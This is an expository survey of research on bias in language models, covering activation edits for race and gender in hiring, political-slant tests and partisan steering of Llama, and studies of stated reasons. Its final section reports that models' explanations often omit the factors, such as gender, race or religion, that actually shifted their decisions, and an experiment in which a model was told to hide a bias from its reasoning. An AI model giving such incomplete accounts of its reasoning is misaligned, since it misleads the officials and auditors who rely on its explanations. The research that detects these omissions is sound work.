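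LLaMA's results were worse. Averaging lowered its BiasScore by 32% in admissions, but White applicants went from the lowest acceptance rate to the highest. In hiring, averaging reversed the bias and made it larger, raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 85% for White applicants and lowering it from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace found in one setting works in another. Gemma's subspace from admissions worked in hiring, where it cut the BiasScore by 63%. It failed when they presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and Gemma rejected about 96% of applicants. A subspace learned from lists did work on paragraphs. LLaMA's subspaces did not transfer usefully to any new setting.

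### Why only one of the edits transferred

Karvonen and Marks moved from invented scenarios to real resumes, which seems a bigger step than moving from a paragraph to a list. Their edit may have kept working because it changes less of each activation. It sets a fixed value along one direction for race and one for gender, whereas Nguyen and Tan replaced values along 500 directions in Gemma, about a quarter of the total, and 1,000 in LLaMA, about a third. That many directions probably carry information about the format of the prompt or the form of the answer as well as race. Deleting 500 random directions from Gemma made it reject everyone in both original tasks, which shows that such a large change can easily disrupt the model.

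How each study located race inside the model also matters. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce changes in the decision, so it may have captured how race affects a yes-or-no answer to one particular prompt. Karvonen and Marks averaged over varied scenarios without using the model's decisions. They also edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token, where the model is about to answer, at a single layer. If a new format changes where the model combines the name with the qualifications, an edit in one place can miss it.

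Model size is another possible reason, since larger models may represent race more consistently. Nguyen and Tan's models had 2 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and those that Karvonen and Marks edited had 12 to 27 billion. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Running the midpoint edit on Gemma 2B, with both paragraphs and lists, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

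### When race or gender is relevant

Karvonen and Marks aim to remove only the influence of race and gender on a model's decisions, not every association with them. A candidate's name should not affect whether she gets an interview for an IT job, but a medical assistant that ignored a patient's sex would give worse advice about cancer screening, and a chatbot that ignored race could not properly answer a question about racial harassment at work. The edit affects relevant and irrelevant uses alike, so whoever runs the model has to decide when to switch it on.

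Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, try to train a model to make this distinction. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair according to whether the difference should affect a good answer. Where it should not, they trained the model to give both people equally good answers. A separate model scores the answers and may favour one group, so they compare answers under the same prompt. For example, they rewrite the answer to a man as if it were for a woman, score it and the original answer to the woman under her prompt, and then do the reverse. The training narrowed the differences between groups, and the model still adapted its answers where race or gender mattered. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences.

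Removing race from screening decisions can be controversial even when the resumes are identical. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares its results with experiments in which human employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White ones. Some people might defend a model that favours Black applicants as a counterweight. Others might argue that each candidate is entitled to a decision that ignores race, whatever other employers do. Editing the model to ignore race enforces the second view, but measuring the model's activations cannot show that this view is right.

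A model may also need information about someone's group to interpret other facts about them fairly, as with the irregular hours in the city's welfare claims. Tests that swap names on identical resumes cannot detect the harm done by removing that information.

Removing race and gender from a model also leaves its other biases in place. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that models on average penalised disabled candidates while favouring Black and female ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can make others worse. A developer who removes race should therefore also test for effects on disability, age and religion.

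### Who can make the edit

Editing activations requires reading and overwriting them while the model runs. Anyone can do this with an open model, whose parameters are available to download. Customers of a commercial model normally see only its outputs, so Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for bias but could not try to correct it by editing activations. An employer that uses such a model would depend on the provider to build in the edit.

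Outside auditors can detect bias more easily than they can remove it. Karvonen and Marks found every gap in interview rates by changing names or colleges and counting the answers, which requires no access to activations. Auditors could check a provider's edit the same way if the provider let them run enough resumes through the edited model with the employer's actual prompts.

A model's internals may still reveal something that its outputs do not. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved about 27% of Black-named applicants and about 27% of White-named applicants. Yet the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. When they multiplied that difference by 40 and added it to the activations at certain middle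 layers, nearly all the approvals for a sample of White-named applicants turned into denials. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for Black-named applicants who had been denied had much less effect.

This shows that the model encodes information related to race that can affect its decisions, but not that this information affects them in normal use. Tripathy and Buckmann had to amplify the signal heavily to change the decisions, and the model's ordinary decisions were fair by their test. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people may be able to interpret, but found no feature that clearly represented race. Researchers can therefore change a model's behaviour by adjusting a direction linked to race without knowing exactly what that direction represents.

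*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a similar effect with a direction that represents a person's expertise. On the same 111 resumes, strengthening this direction raised the hiring rate of Gemma-2-2B (a newer model than the Gemma 2B that Nguyen and Tan used) from 50% to 75%, and reversing it lowered the rate to 25%. In a separate test with professional questions, mentioning the user's race or gender changed the expertise score in some models but hardly changed the reading level of their answers. Reading level is a crude measure of bias, so the answers may have differed in ways it missed. An auditor might treat a change in the expertise score as a reason to test more decisions.

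### Newer models and other tasks

Studies from 2026 confirm the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, but not always its size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. Every model released since 2024 showed either no clear gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favour of Black-associated names. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

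These gaps are smaller than the 6 to 9 points that Karvonen and Marks found in commercial models. Newer models may be fairer, but the prompts also differ. Gao and colleagues gave the firm, job title and location, but didn't describe the company's culture or limit how many candidates to accept. Adding those details made apparently fair models biased in the earlier study, and the newer results don't show whether it still would.

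Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 models on 177 occupations. In relative terms, models trained to follow instructions chose female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The researchers compared ten models with versions that had not yet had this training and found that the training amplified all three effects. They also found matching changes in the activations of several models, but did not try to remove them.

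The clearest evidence against editing comes from a different task, recommending films and books. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared models' recommendations for users with the same history but a different stated gender. They then removed a gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to gender. This reduced the internal difference between men and women, but the recommendations became more different in all three conditions they measured. In the film test with Qwen3-32B, the internal difference fell by a factor of nearly eight, while the difference between the lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists.

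This result does not directly contradict Karvonen and Marks, who edited every layer and moved activations to a midpoint. A ranked list of ten titles is easier to disturb than a yes-or-no answer, so part of the increase may come from general disruption. But the result shows that a smaller difference inside a model is not evidence of fairer outputs, so anyone who edits a model has to measure its outputs again for each task.

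Anderson and colleagues report better results for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, which resembles a welfare office's system more than a chatbot does. They used a language model to create records of hypothetical people of another race, changing the race entry and any other features it predicted race would have affected. This partly answers the objection that changing only race produces unrealistic records, but the result then depends on assumptions built into the language model about what race affects. Their method improved fairness on several prediction tasks, though they treat race as having only two values and say that the method cannot certify a system as fair.

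None of these studies tested an edit in an employer's hiring process. Even the resume test that Karvonen and Marks designed to be realistic had no detailed job description, and it ended with the model's recommendation, so it didn't measure whether recruiters would follow it.

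## Experiments on political slant inside language models

Political slant in a chatbot is harder to measure than racial bias in a hiring model. Researchers can detect the racial bias by counting interview offers, but a chatbot's answer about abortion or taxes contains no decision to count, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

Slant matters because voters already ask chatbots about politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with the chatbot Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most of these users wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help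 choosing in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. A slanted answer could have more influence in these contests, because voters know little else about the options. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have recommended candidates.

### Questionnaires and open prompts

Many studies give a model a political questionnaire, such as the Political Compass test, and make it agree or disagree with statements like "The government should regulate corporations more." Models usually score left of centre on these tests. When other studies let the same models answer in their own words, they often look balanced.

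Both results can be right. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 52% and the right-wing answer 48% on 25 of 30 statements, and the reverse on the other five. A questionnaire that records the more likely answer will place the model on the left 25 times out of 30, which looks strongly partisan. If the model can answer freely, it may list both sides' arguments every time.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of the test format. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use. But even a small lean matters if it nearly always goes the same way and a voter asks for a one-word recommendation. Free answers can also be slanted in the evidence they choose or the side they present first. Andrew Hall, a political economist,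 and two co-authors asked users to judge the models' slant instead of giving the models a questionnaire. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. This suggests that the lean is more than an artefact of questionnaires, although users may also perceive slant in an accurate answer that they dislike.

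### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies mostly test their models with open prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a kind of counterfactual test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grader model judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

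In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, which told Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. GPT-5 graded a subsample as a check and agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. Two models can still agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

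Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. In October 2026 the company reported even-handedness scores of 99% for all three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, could not find out how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. In its own test of 36 pairs, graders from other companies passed between 34 and 36 for each of two Claude models. The website also repeated one request, for an email to a neighbour, ten times for each party. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. One request cannot establish a general slant, but the varying answers show that testing each prompt only once can mislead.

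OpenAI's test scores each answer on its own. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and each topic comes in five versions that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A grader model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

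The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, emotionally charged questions produced a moderate amount, and strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues in one week before the midterms, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If political topics were as common in ChatGPT, up to about one in 575 of its political responses could show signs of bias.

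The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that flatters liberals and conservatives equally would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on OpenAI's. One that writes acceptable essays for both parties, but consistently writes slightly better ones for one party, might pass OpenAI's test and fail Anthropic's.

### A partisan direction in Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. She gave it 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023 and recorded its activations. At each of the model's 32 layers, she then trained a probe, a formula that multiplies each of the 4,096 activations by a weight and adds the results. A high total means the tweet is probably Republican, and a low total means it is probably Democratic. The weights define a direction in the space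 of activations.

At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet had a 94.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. When Tam tested probes on tweets they had not been trained on, the AUC was 0.935. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance. Subtracting one party's average activations from the other's, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715.

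Yet when Tam showed the model a tweet and asked which party its author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. She concludes that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. Part of the gap arises because accuracy and AUC measure different things. Many tweets, such as holiday greetings, contain no clue to the author's party, and these lower accuracy more than AUC. Suppose 30% of each party's tweets are like this, and a detector gives them all the same middling score but sorts the rest perfectly. It has to guess on 30% of tweets and gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 85%. AUC is based on pairs of tweets, one from each party, and the detector has to guess only when both lack clues. This happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs, so its AUC is 0.955.

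This cannot account for the whole gap. For such a detector to be right only 64.4% of the time, about 71% of tweets would have to lack clues, and its AUC would then be about 0.75. The gap may also arise because the probe learned from thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without such training. The probe may have picked up patterns that the model never uses to judge partisanship, such as the favourite topics of members who tweet a lot. As with the directions for race and gender, only an intervention can show whether this direction affects what the model writes.

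### What happened when Tam changed the direction

Tam tried three interventions at layer 18 on 150 prompts about contested issues. She removed the partisan component of the activations, pushed it to the left, or pushed it to the right. The table summarises four of her examples.

| Prompt | Component removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patient care | give everyone insurance and be fairer | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
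| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but may cost jobs | raise the earnings of millions | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | lead to a public health crisis | be "reckless", in words attributed to a Democrat | raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the US Senate | the progressive wing of his party | the radical left |

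Pushing the model left or right often reversed its position. It also led the model to make up quotations from real politicians and commentators, usually people whose known views matched the direction of the push. When asked where to move within the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

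However, pushing the model along this direction does not consistently move its answers left or right. When pushed right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare and changed only its source, citing medical associations instead of a Democratic politician. On enlarging the Supreme Court, it criticised the idea when pushed left and partly defended it when pushed right.

Removing the component also had uneven effects. The answer about Sanders became a plain biographical fact and the one about the minimum wage was balanced, but the answer about Medicare for All was recognisably conservative and the one about Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests this may be because the lean is spread throughout the model, partisanship occupies more than one direction, or later layers restore what the edit removed. She treats the edit as a way to weaken partisan content rather than a guarantee of neutrality.

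The examples do not include the model's unedited answers, so they cannot show how much of this the removal caused. Tam's second paper gives an unedited answer to the prompt about Medicare for All, and it describes the policy neutrally, so the edited answer is the more partisan of the two. The difference may come from how she presented the prompts, since the model continued the sentence in the first paper but replied like a chatbot in the second. If so, the model's neutrality depends partly on whether the prompt looks like a conversation.

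Judging slant by eye is also difficult. Tam describes the edited answer about enlarging the Supreme Court as left-leaning, but the example she prints calls the idea a disaster for American democracy, a view more common among conservatives. A blind comparison by readers from both parties would have been stronger evidence.

### Before and after alignment training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In her second paper, Tam compared the Llama model before this training (the base model) and after it (the Instruct model), using 84 prompts on politics, history, science and everyday matters.

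The base model often produced partisan text, though not always for the same side. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All a disaster. When the prompt began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the model continued as if the foundation were writing. The Instruct model called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides. It described the Heritage Foundation from the outside.

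Tam also measured where each prompt fell along the partisan direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39. She concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's output.

The best support for this is Tam's earlier finding that the Instruct model, which usually gives balanced answers, still separates the parties' tweets almost perfectly. The comparison with the base model is weaker evidence than it seems, because she trained the probe on the Instruct model's activations. She warns that the base model's scores therefore cannot be read as partisan. She would need a separate probe for the base model to find out how it represented partisanship before alignment training.

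Even the Instruct model's scores are easy to misread. They averaged 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, although Tam found the answers neutral. An auditor who saw only that average might have called the model right-leaning. Tam traced about two thirds of it to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets she used, not the model's answers. Most of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, numbered text, which Republicans happened to use more often in those tweets.

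To test the disconnection directly, Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to particular kinds of partisan language, such as attacks on the Biden administration. She then added these features to both models' activations. The base model's text changed with the added features, calling federal diversity programmes "a joke" in one case and a moral imperative in another, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. The partisan scores shifted by exactly the same amount in both models, and Tam takes this as a sign that the representations still respond. But the equal shift follows from arithmetic, because adding a fixed list of numbers to an activation changes its score by a fixed amount in any model, regardless of how the model uses that activation.

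The disconnection also cannot be complete, because pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction changed its answers in the first paper. Alignment training seems to have made the model less sensitive to partisan signals, but a strong enough push can still change its answers. It is not known how strong that push must be, or whether anything in ordinary use comes close.

Both papers study one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Their definition of partisanship comes from politicians' tweets, which are more combative than most people's political writing and reflect the issues of 2016 to 2023. Larger models may represent partisanship differently, and other companies' alignment training may have different effects.

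### Knowledge of partisanship and its misuse

A model can have a partisan direction without being biased. It needs to recognise how Republicans and Democrats argue in order to describe each side fairly, and Anthropic wants Claude to explain views in terms that the people who hold them would recognise. Deleting this knowledge could make a model worse at explaining those views without making it neutral, as the answer about Medicare for All suggests.

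But the same knowledge can be used to slant a model. Anyone who controls how an open model runs could push its answers towards one party, and a company could do so with its own model. Written instructions can also alter a model's slant without changing its internals. Business customers who build on Claude can set it up to reflect their own political views, within Anthropic's usage policy. Voters who use the resulting chatbot see only its answers, which may sound as measured as before.

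Tam is more worried about slant that nobody intends. She argues that a model may infer its user's politics during a conversation and adjust its answers to match. Her experiments do not test this, because she changed the activations herself and did not compare users who had revealed different views. OpenAI's finding that emotionally charged questions draw out more biased answers is closer to a test, and it is consistent with her argument. A fuller test would involve long conversations with users of different politics, each ending with the same factual question. Anthropic's main test would miss such an effect because it covers only one answer to one short prompt.

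### Who may define neutrality

Each of these tests uses a different definition of neutrality. Anthropic's paired prompts require equal treatment of opposing sides, OpenAI's rubric requires the model not to express its own opinions, and Hall's method relies on what users perceive. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Equal treatment conflicts with accuracy when one side has the facts wrong. A model that argued equally well for and against evolution would be even-handed but misleading. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to present several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide where consensus exists. Relying on users' perceptions avoids giving that decision to a company, but could reward a model for softening unpopular facts. The political centre also differs between countries, and both companies' tests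 mainly concern US politics.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

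In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which guides federal purchasing, told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their procedures by March 2026. Companies must provide documentation about their models and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. The order allows companies to show compliance through their models' instructions, specifications and test results, and discourages agencies from demanding the parameters. Agencies will therefore judge neutrality without examining a model's internals. A model like Llama could comply even though it contains a partisan direction, which is reasonable if the direction only represents knowledge.

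Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as the image generator it cites, which changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. People on the left and right can object to that. The order's principle of neutrality is harder to defend by Binns's standard of public reason, because the only dogma it gives as an example is one that the president's opponents tend to support. Both sides would find it easier to accept a rule against deliberately favouring any party's doctrine.

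The order applies only to what the government buys, but its influence may reach further. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", and Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes AI companies as on the defensive against accusations of bias from the right. Lazar's question about who has the right to use power applies to both the companies and the government. No one elected the companies that decide how chatbots discuss politics with millions of voters, and the government, though it has a mandate, has an interest in how chatbots describe its policies. Publishing the tests reduces the need to trust either. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so a political party or newspaper that finds them slanted can write and run its own prompt pairs.

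## Whether a model's stated reasons reveal its biases

Officials and citizens are more likely to meet a language model's stated reasons than any other kind of explanation. Anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer, and it can always write something, whereas few officials can examine its activations and few voters will run a thousand pairs of prompts. If the city used a language model to select claims for investigation, every file could contain a paragraph of fluent reasons. If that paragraph didn't mention ethnicity, an official might conclude that ethnicity had played no part.

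### Reasons that leave out gender

Turpin and colleagues showed early on, in 2023, that a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) write in *Walk the Talk?* that the 2023 work showed explanations can hide social bias, a model's reliance on misleading patterns and its tendency to agree with the user.

Matton and colleagues built a similar example of their own. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse: a highly intelligent, compassionate man of 54, or a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, who had become the woman, 70% of the time, although it would have kept preferring the 26-year-old if gender had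 made no difference. One explanation from the first version credited the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, and one from the second credited the older applicant's experience. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

Each explanation looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares the two versions. Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each factor in a question, they measure how much the model's answers shift when another model rewrites that factor, and how often the explanations cite it. The score is the correlation between these two measurements across the factors. Suppose changing a missing payslip shifts the city model's answers by 0.4, and its explanations cite the payslip 90% of the time. For a mention of a mosque the figures are 0.3 and 0%, and for the claimant's working hours they are 0.1 and 60%. The correlation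 is only 0.14, even though the explanations usually name the most influential factor.

An official who saw a low score would know to be cautious but not what the model leaves out, so the researchers also looked for patterns in the omissions. On medical questions, for example, the three models they tested gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

### How to find factors that a model does not mention

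An auditor would think of testing for gender in nursing, but other factors are harder to guess. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized biases. Their method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model. It has five steps:

1. *Propose factors.* A language model reads 30 applications and suggests what might influence a decision, such as gender or writing style. It does not see the decisions of the model under test.
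2. *Set aside what the tested model openly cites.* If it cites a factor in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions, the researchers drop that factor.
3. *Rewrite the applications.* A language model writes two versions of each, one with more of the factor and one with less. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, because the rewriting had changed something else too.
4. *Count the flips.* The tested model decides on both versions. A flip is a pair in which it accepts one version and rejects the other.
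5. *Read the reasons behind the flips.* The researchers report a factor if the flips lean significantly in one direction and the model cites the factor in at most 30% of them.

Suppose the city tests 50 factors this way, including whether a claimant's letter mentions a mosque. Out of 1,000 pairs of letters, the model flags only the version that mentions a mosque in 70 pairs and only the version that doesn't in 35. In the other 895 pairs, both versions get the same decision. Mentioning a mosque therefore raises the flag rate by (70 − 35)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points.

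Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so some flips happen by chance. Chance alone would produce about as many in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

(70 − 35)² / (70 + 35) = 35² / 105 ≈ 11.7

If the mosque made no difference, a value at least this high would occur about 0.06% of the time (p ≈ 0.0006). The usual threshold is 5%, but an auditor who applied it to 50 harmless factors would expect two or three false alarms. The method therefore divides the threshold by the number of factors, which gives 0.1% here, and the mosque's p-value is still below that.

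The auditor's last step is to read the model's stated reasons. The auditor reports an unverbalized bias if the reasons mention the mosque in 20 of the 105 flips (19%), but not if they mention it in 40 (38%), although the mosque affected the same number of claimants in both cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing one model to be biased. In 40 cases they told the model to hide the bias from its reasoning, and in another 40 to state it. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It missed the remaining hidden biases because the software that checks the model's reasons misclassified ordinary financial language as a mention of the factor behind the bias.

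### Hiring, loans and admissions

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: two versions of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. For hiring, they used the resumes from Karvonen and Marks's study, and for loans and university admissions they used invented applications. Every model had at least one unverbalized bias. The table gives the size of the effects in percentage points.

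| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Five models favoured women (2.8 to 5.1) | Five favoured Black candidates (2.7 to 5.1) | One favoured Spanish speakers (4.0) |
| Loans | Five favoured women (1.5 to 2.8) | Two favoured minorities (2.0 to 6.0) | One favoured minority religions (3.7), three favoured proficient English (2.1 to 4.8), two favoured a formal tone (3.3 to 4.4) |
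| Admissions | Three favoured women (2.6 to 6.0) | Four favoured minorities (2.6 to 5.8) | None |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a religious bias in its loan decisions. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, it approved one and rejected the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed between the two versions.

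The published p-value implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. A flip in a single applicant's case is therefore weak evidence that religion decided it. In most pairs the decision did not change, so the debt ratio may well have been an important reason, as the model wrote. But its reasons were incomplete because they left out religion, which changed a small share of decisions.

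Many other factors also shifted decisions, but the models cited them. In hiring, these included how near a candidate lived and whether the candidate had international experience. In the loan task, the method set aside 97% of the factors proposed for QwQ-32B because the model cited them. Religion was a hidden factor only for Claude, since the other six models cited it too often to meet the definition. Stated reasons therefore revealed a good deal about how these models decided, but the omissions mostly concerned gender and race, the factors an audit for discrimination most needs to find.

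Arcuschin and colleagues also applied their method to the set-ups of earlier bias studies. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo had six significant biases in English and did not mention four. In a test of religious bias, five of seven biases went unmentioned. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor who reads only a model's reasons could miss most of its social biases.

Grok wrote about demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it counted an applicant's background in their favour because it "adds diversity value", while in loans it called such details irrelevant. The method counts even a dismissal as a citation, so a factor could affect Grok's decisions without being flagged as a hidden bias if Grok had said it didn't matter. Of the 30 factors that the researchers flagged in the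 other six models, they did not flag 27 in Grok. Seventeen of these had no significant effect on its decisions, but the other 10 were not flagged only because Grok had mentioned them.

Training a model to reason at length did not make its stated reasons more complete in the loan task. QwQ-32B, which had this training, showed as many unverbalized biases as a related model without it.

The method can find only the factors that the first model proposes, and it does not recognise a proxy in the stated reasons. If the city's model wrote that a claimant's "community activities" raised doubts about her working hours, the method might not count this as citing the mosque. It also misses small effects because its threshold is strict. The hiring test used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the preference for women might be different when hiring nurses.

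Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in the descriptive sense and leave others to judge whether a factor is improper. A university might defend a preference for formal writing, but the city could hardly defend investigating people for writing informal letters.

### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

A model can leave a factor out of its stated reasons, but it can also reason openly from a stereotype. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such reasoning correlates with biased answers. The researchers gave five small models questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which a short passage describes two people from different social groups. A question might ask which of them committed a crime. The passage doesn't always contain the answer, and when it doesn't, the only correct reply is that nobody can tell. A larger model judged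 whether each piece of reasoning was biased.

Biased reasoning and biased answers were usually positively correlated, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are biased, 200 of the 1,000 pieces of reasoning are biased, and the correlation is 0.5. Both the answer and its reasoning would then be biased in 120 cases. An auditor who read only the reasoning would miss 80 of the 200 biased answers and wrongly suspect 80 unbiased ones.

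The true link may be stronger than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased. That included answering "unknown" out of caution when the passage contained the answer, a mistake that need not involve a stereotype. The larger model may also have misjudged some of the reasoning. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on the same benchmark. Stereotypes appeared much more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers, but they also appeared in some of the reasoning behind correct ones.

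Rajwal and colleagues then inserted reasoning into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning made all five models' answers fairer, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect. The reasoning a model writes before it answers can therefore influence the answer, though it may leave out other influences.

A model's reasoning can contain warning signs other than open stereotyping. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled about 250,000 pieces of reasoning on BBQ questions for six kinds of behaviour. These included unsupported assumptions about a group, knowledge from outside the passage, and "overthinking", in which the model goes back and forth between the same answers. The researchers counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype. By that measure, 0.72% of the answers from the two models they analysed most closely were biased.

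Overthinking predicted these biased answers better than any other behaviour, including assumptions about groups. A formula based on the labels reached an AUC of 0.98, so it nearly always gave a biased answer a higher score than an unbiased one. But the formula also took into account whether the passage left the question open, and most of the biased answers came from such passages, so its accuracy did not come from the reasoning alone. Biased answers were also so rare that, averaged over stricter and looser settings, only about 44% of the answers it flagged were biased. That is still about 60 times better than flagging at random, and would help an auditor who can check only a few hundred answers out of many thousands.

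### Whether having to give reasons makes decisions fairer

Having to write down their reasons may make officials decide more carefully, but the evidence is mixed on whether it makes language models fairer. Karvonen and Marks found smaller racial gaps when models wrote brief reasons before answering, and Arcuschin and colleagues think this may be why the effects they found were smaller than those in the earlier study. Rajwal and colleagues tested five models and found that step-by-step reasoning made some fairer and others less fair.

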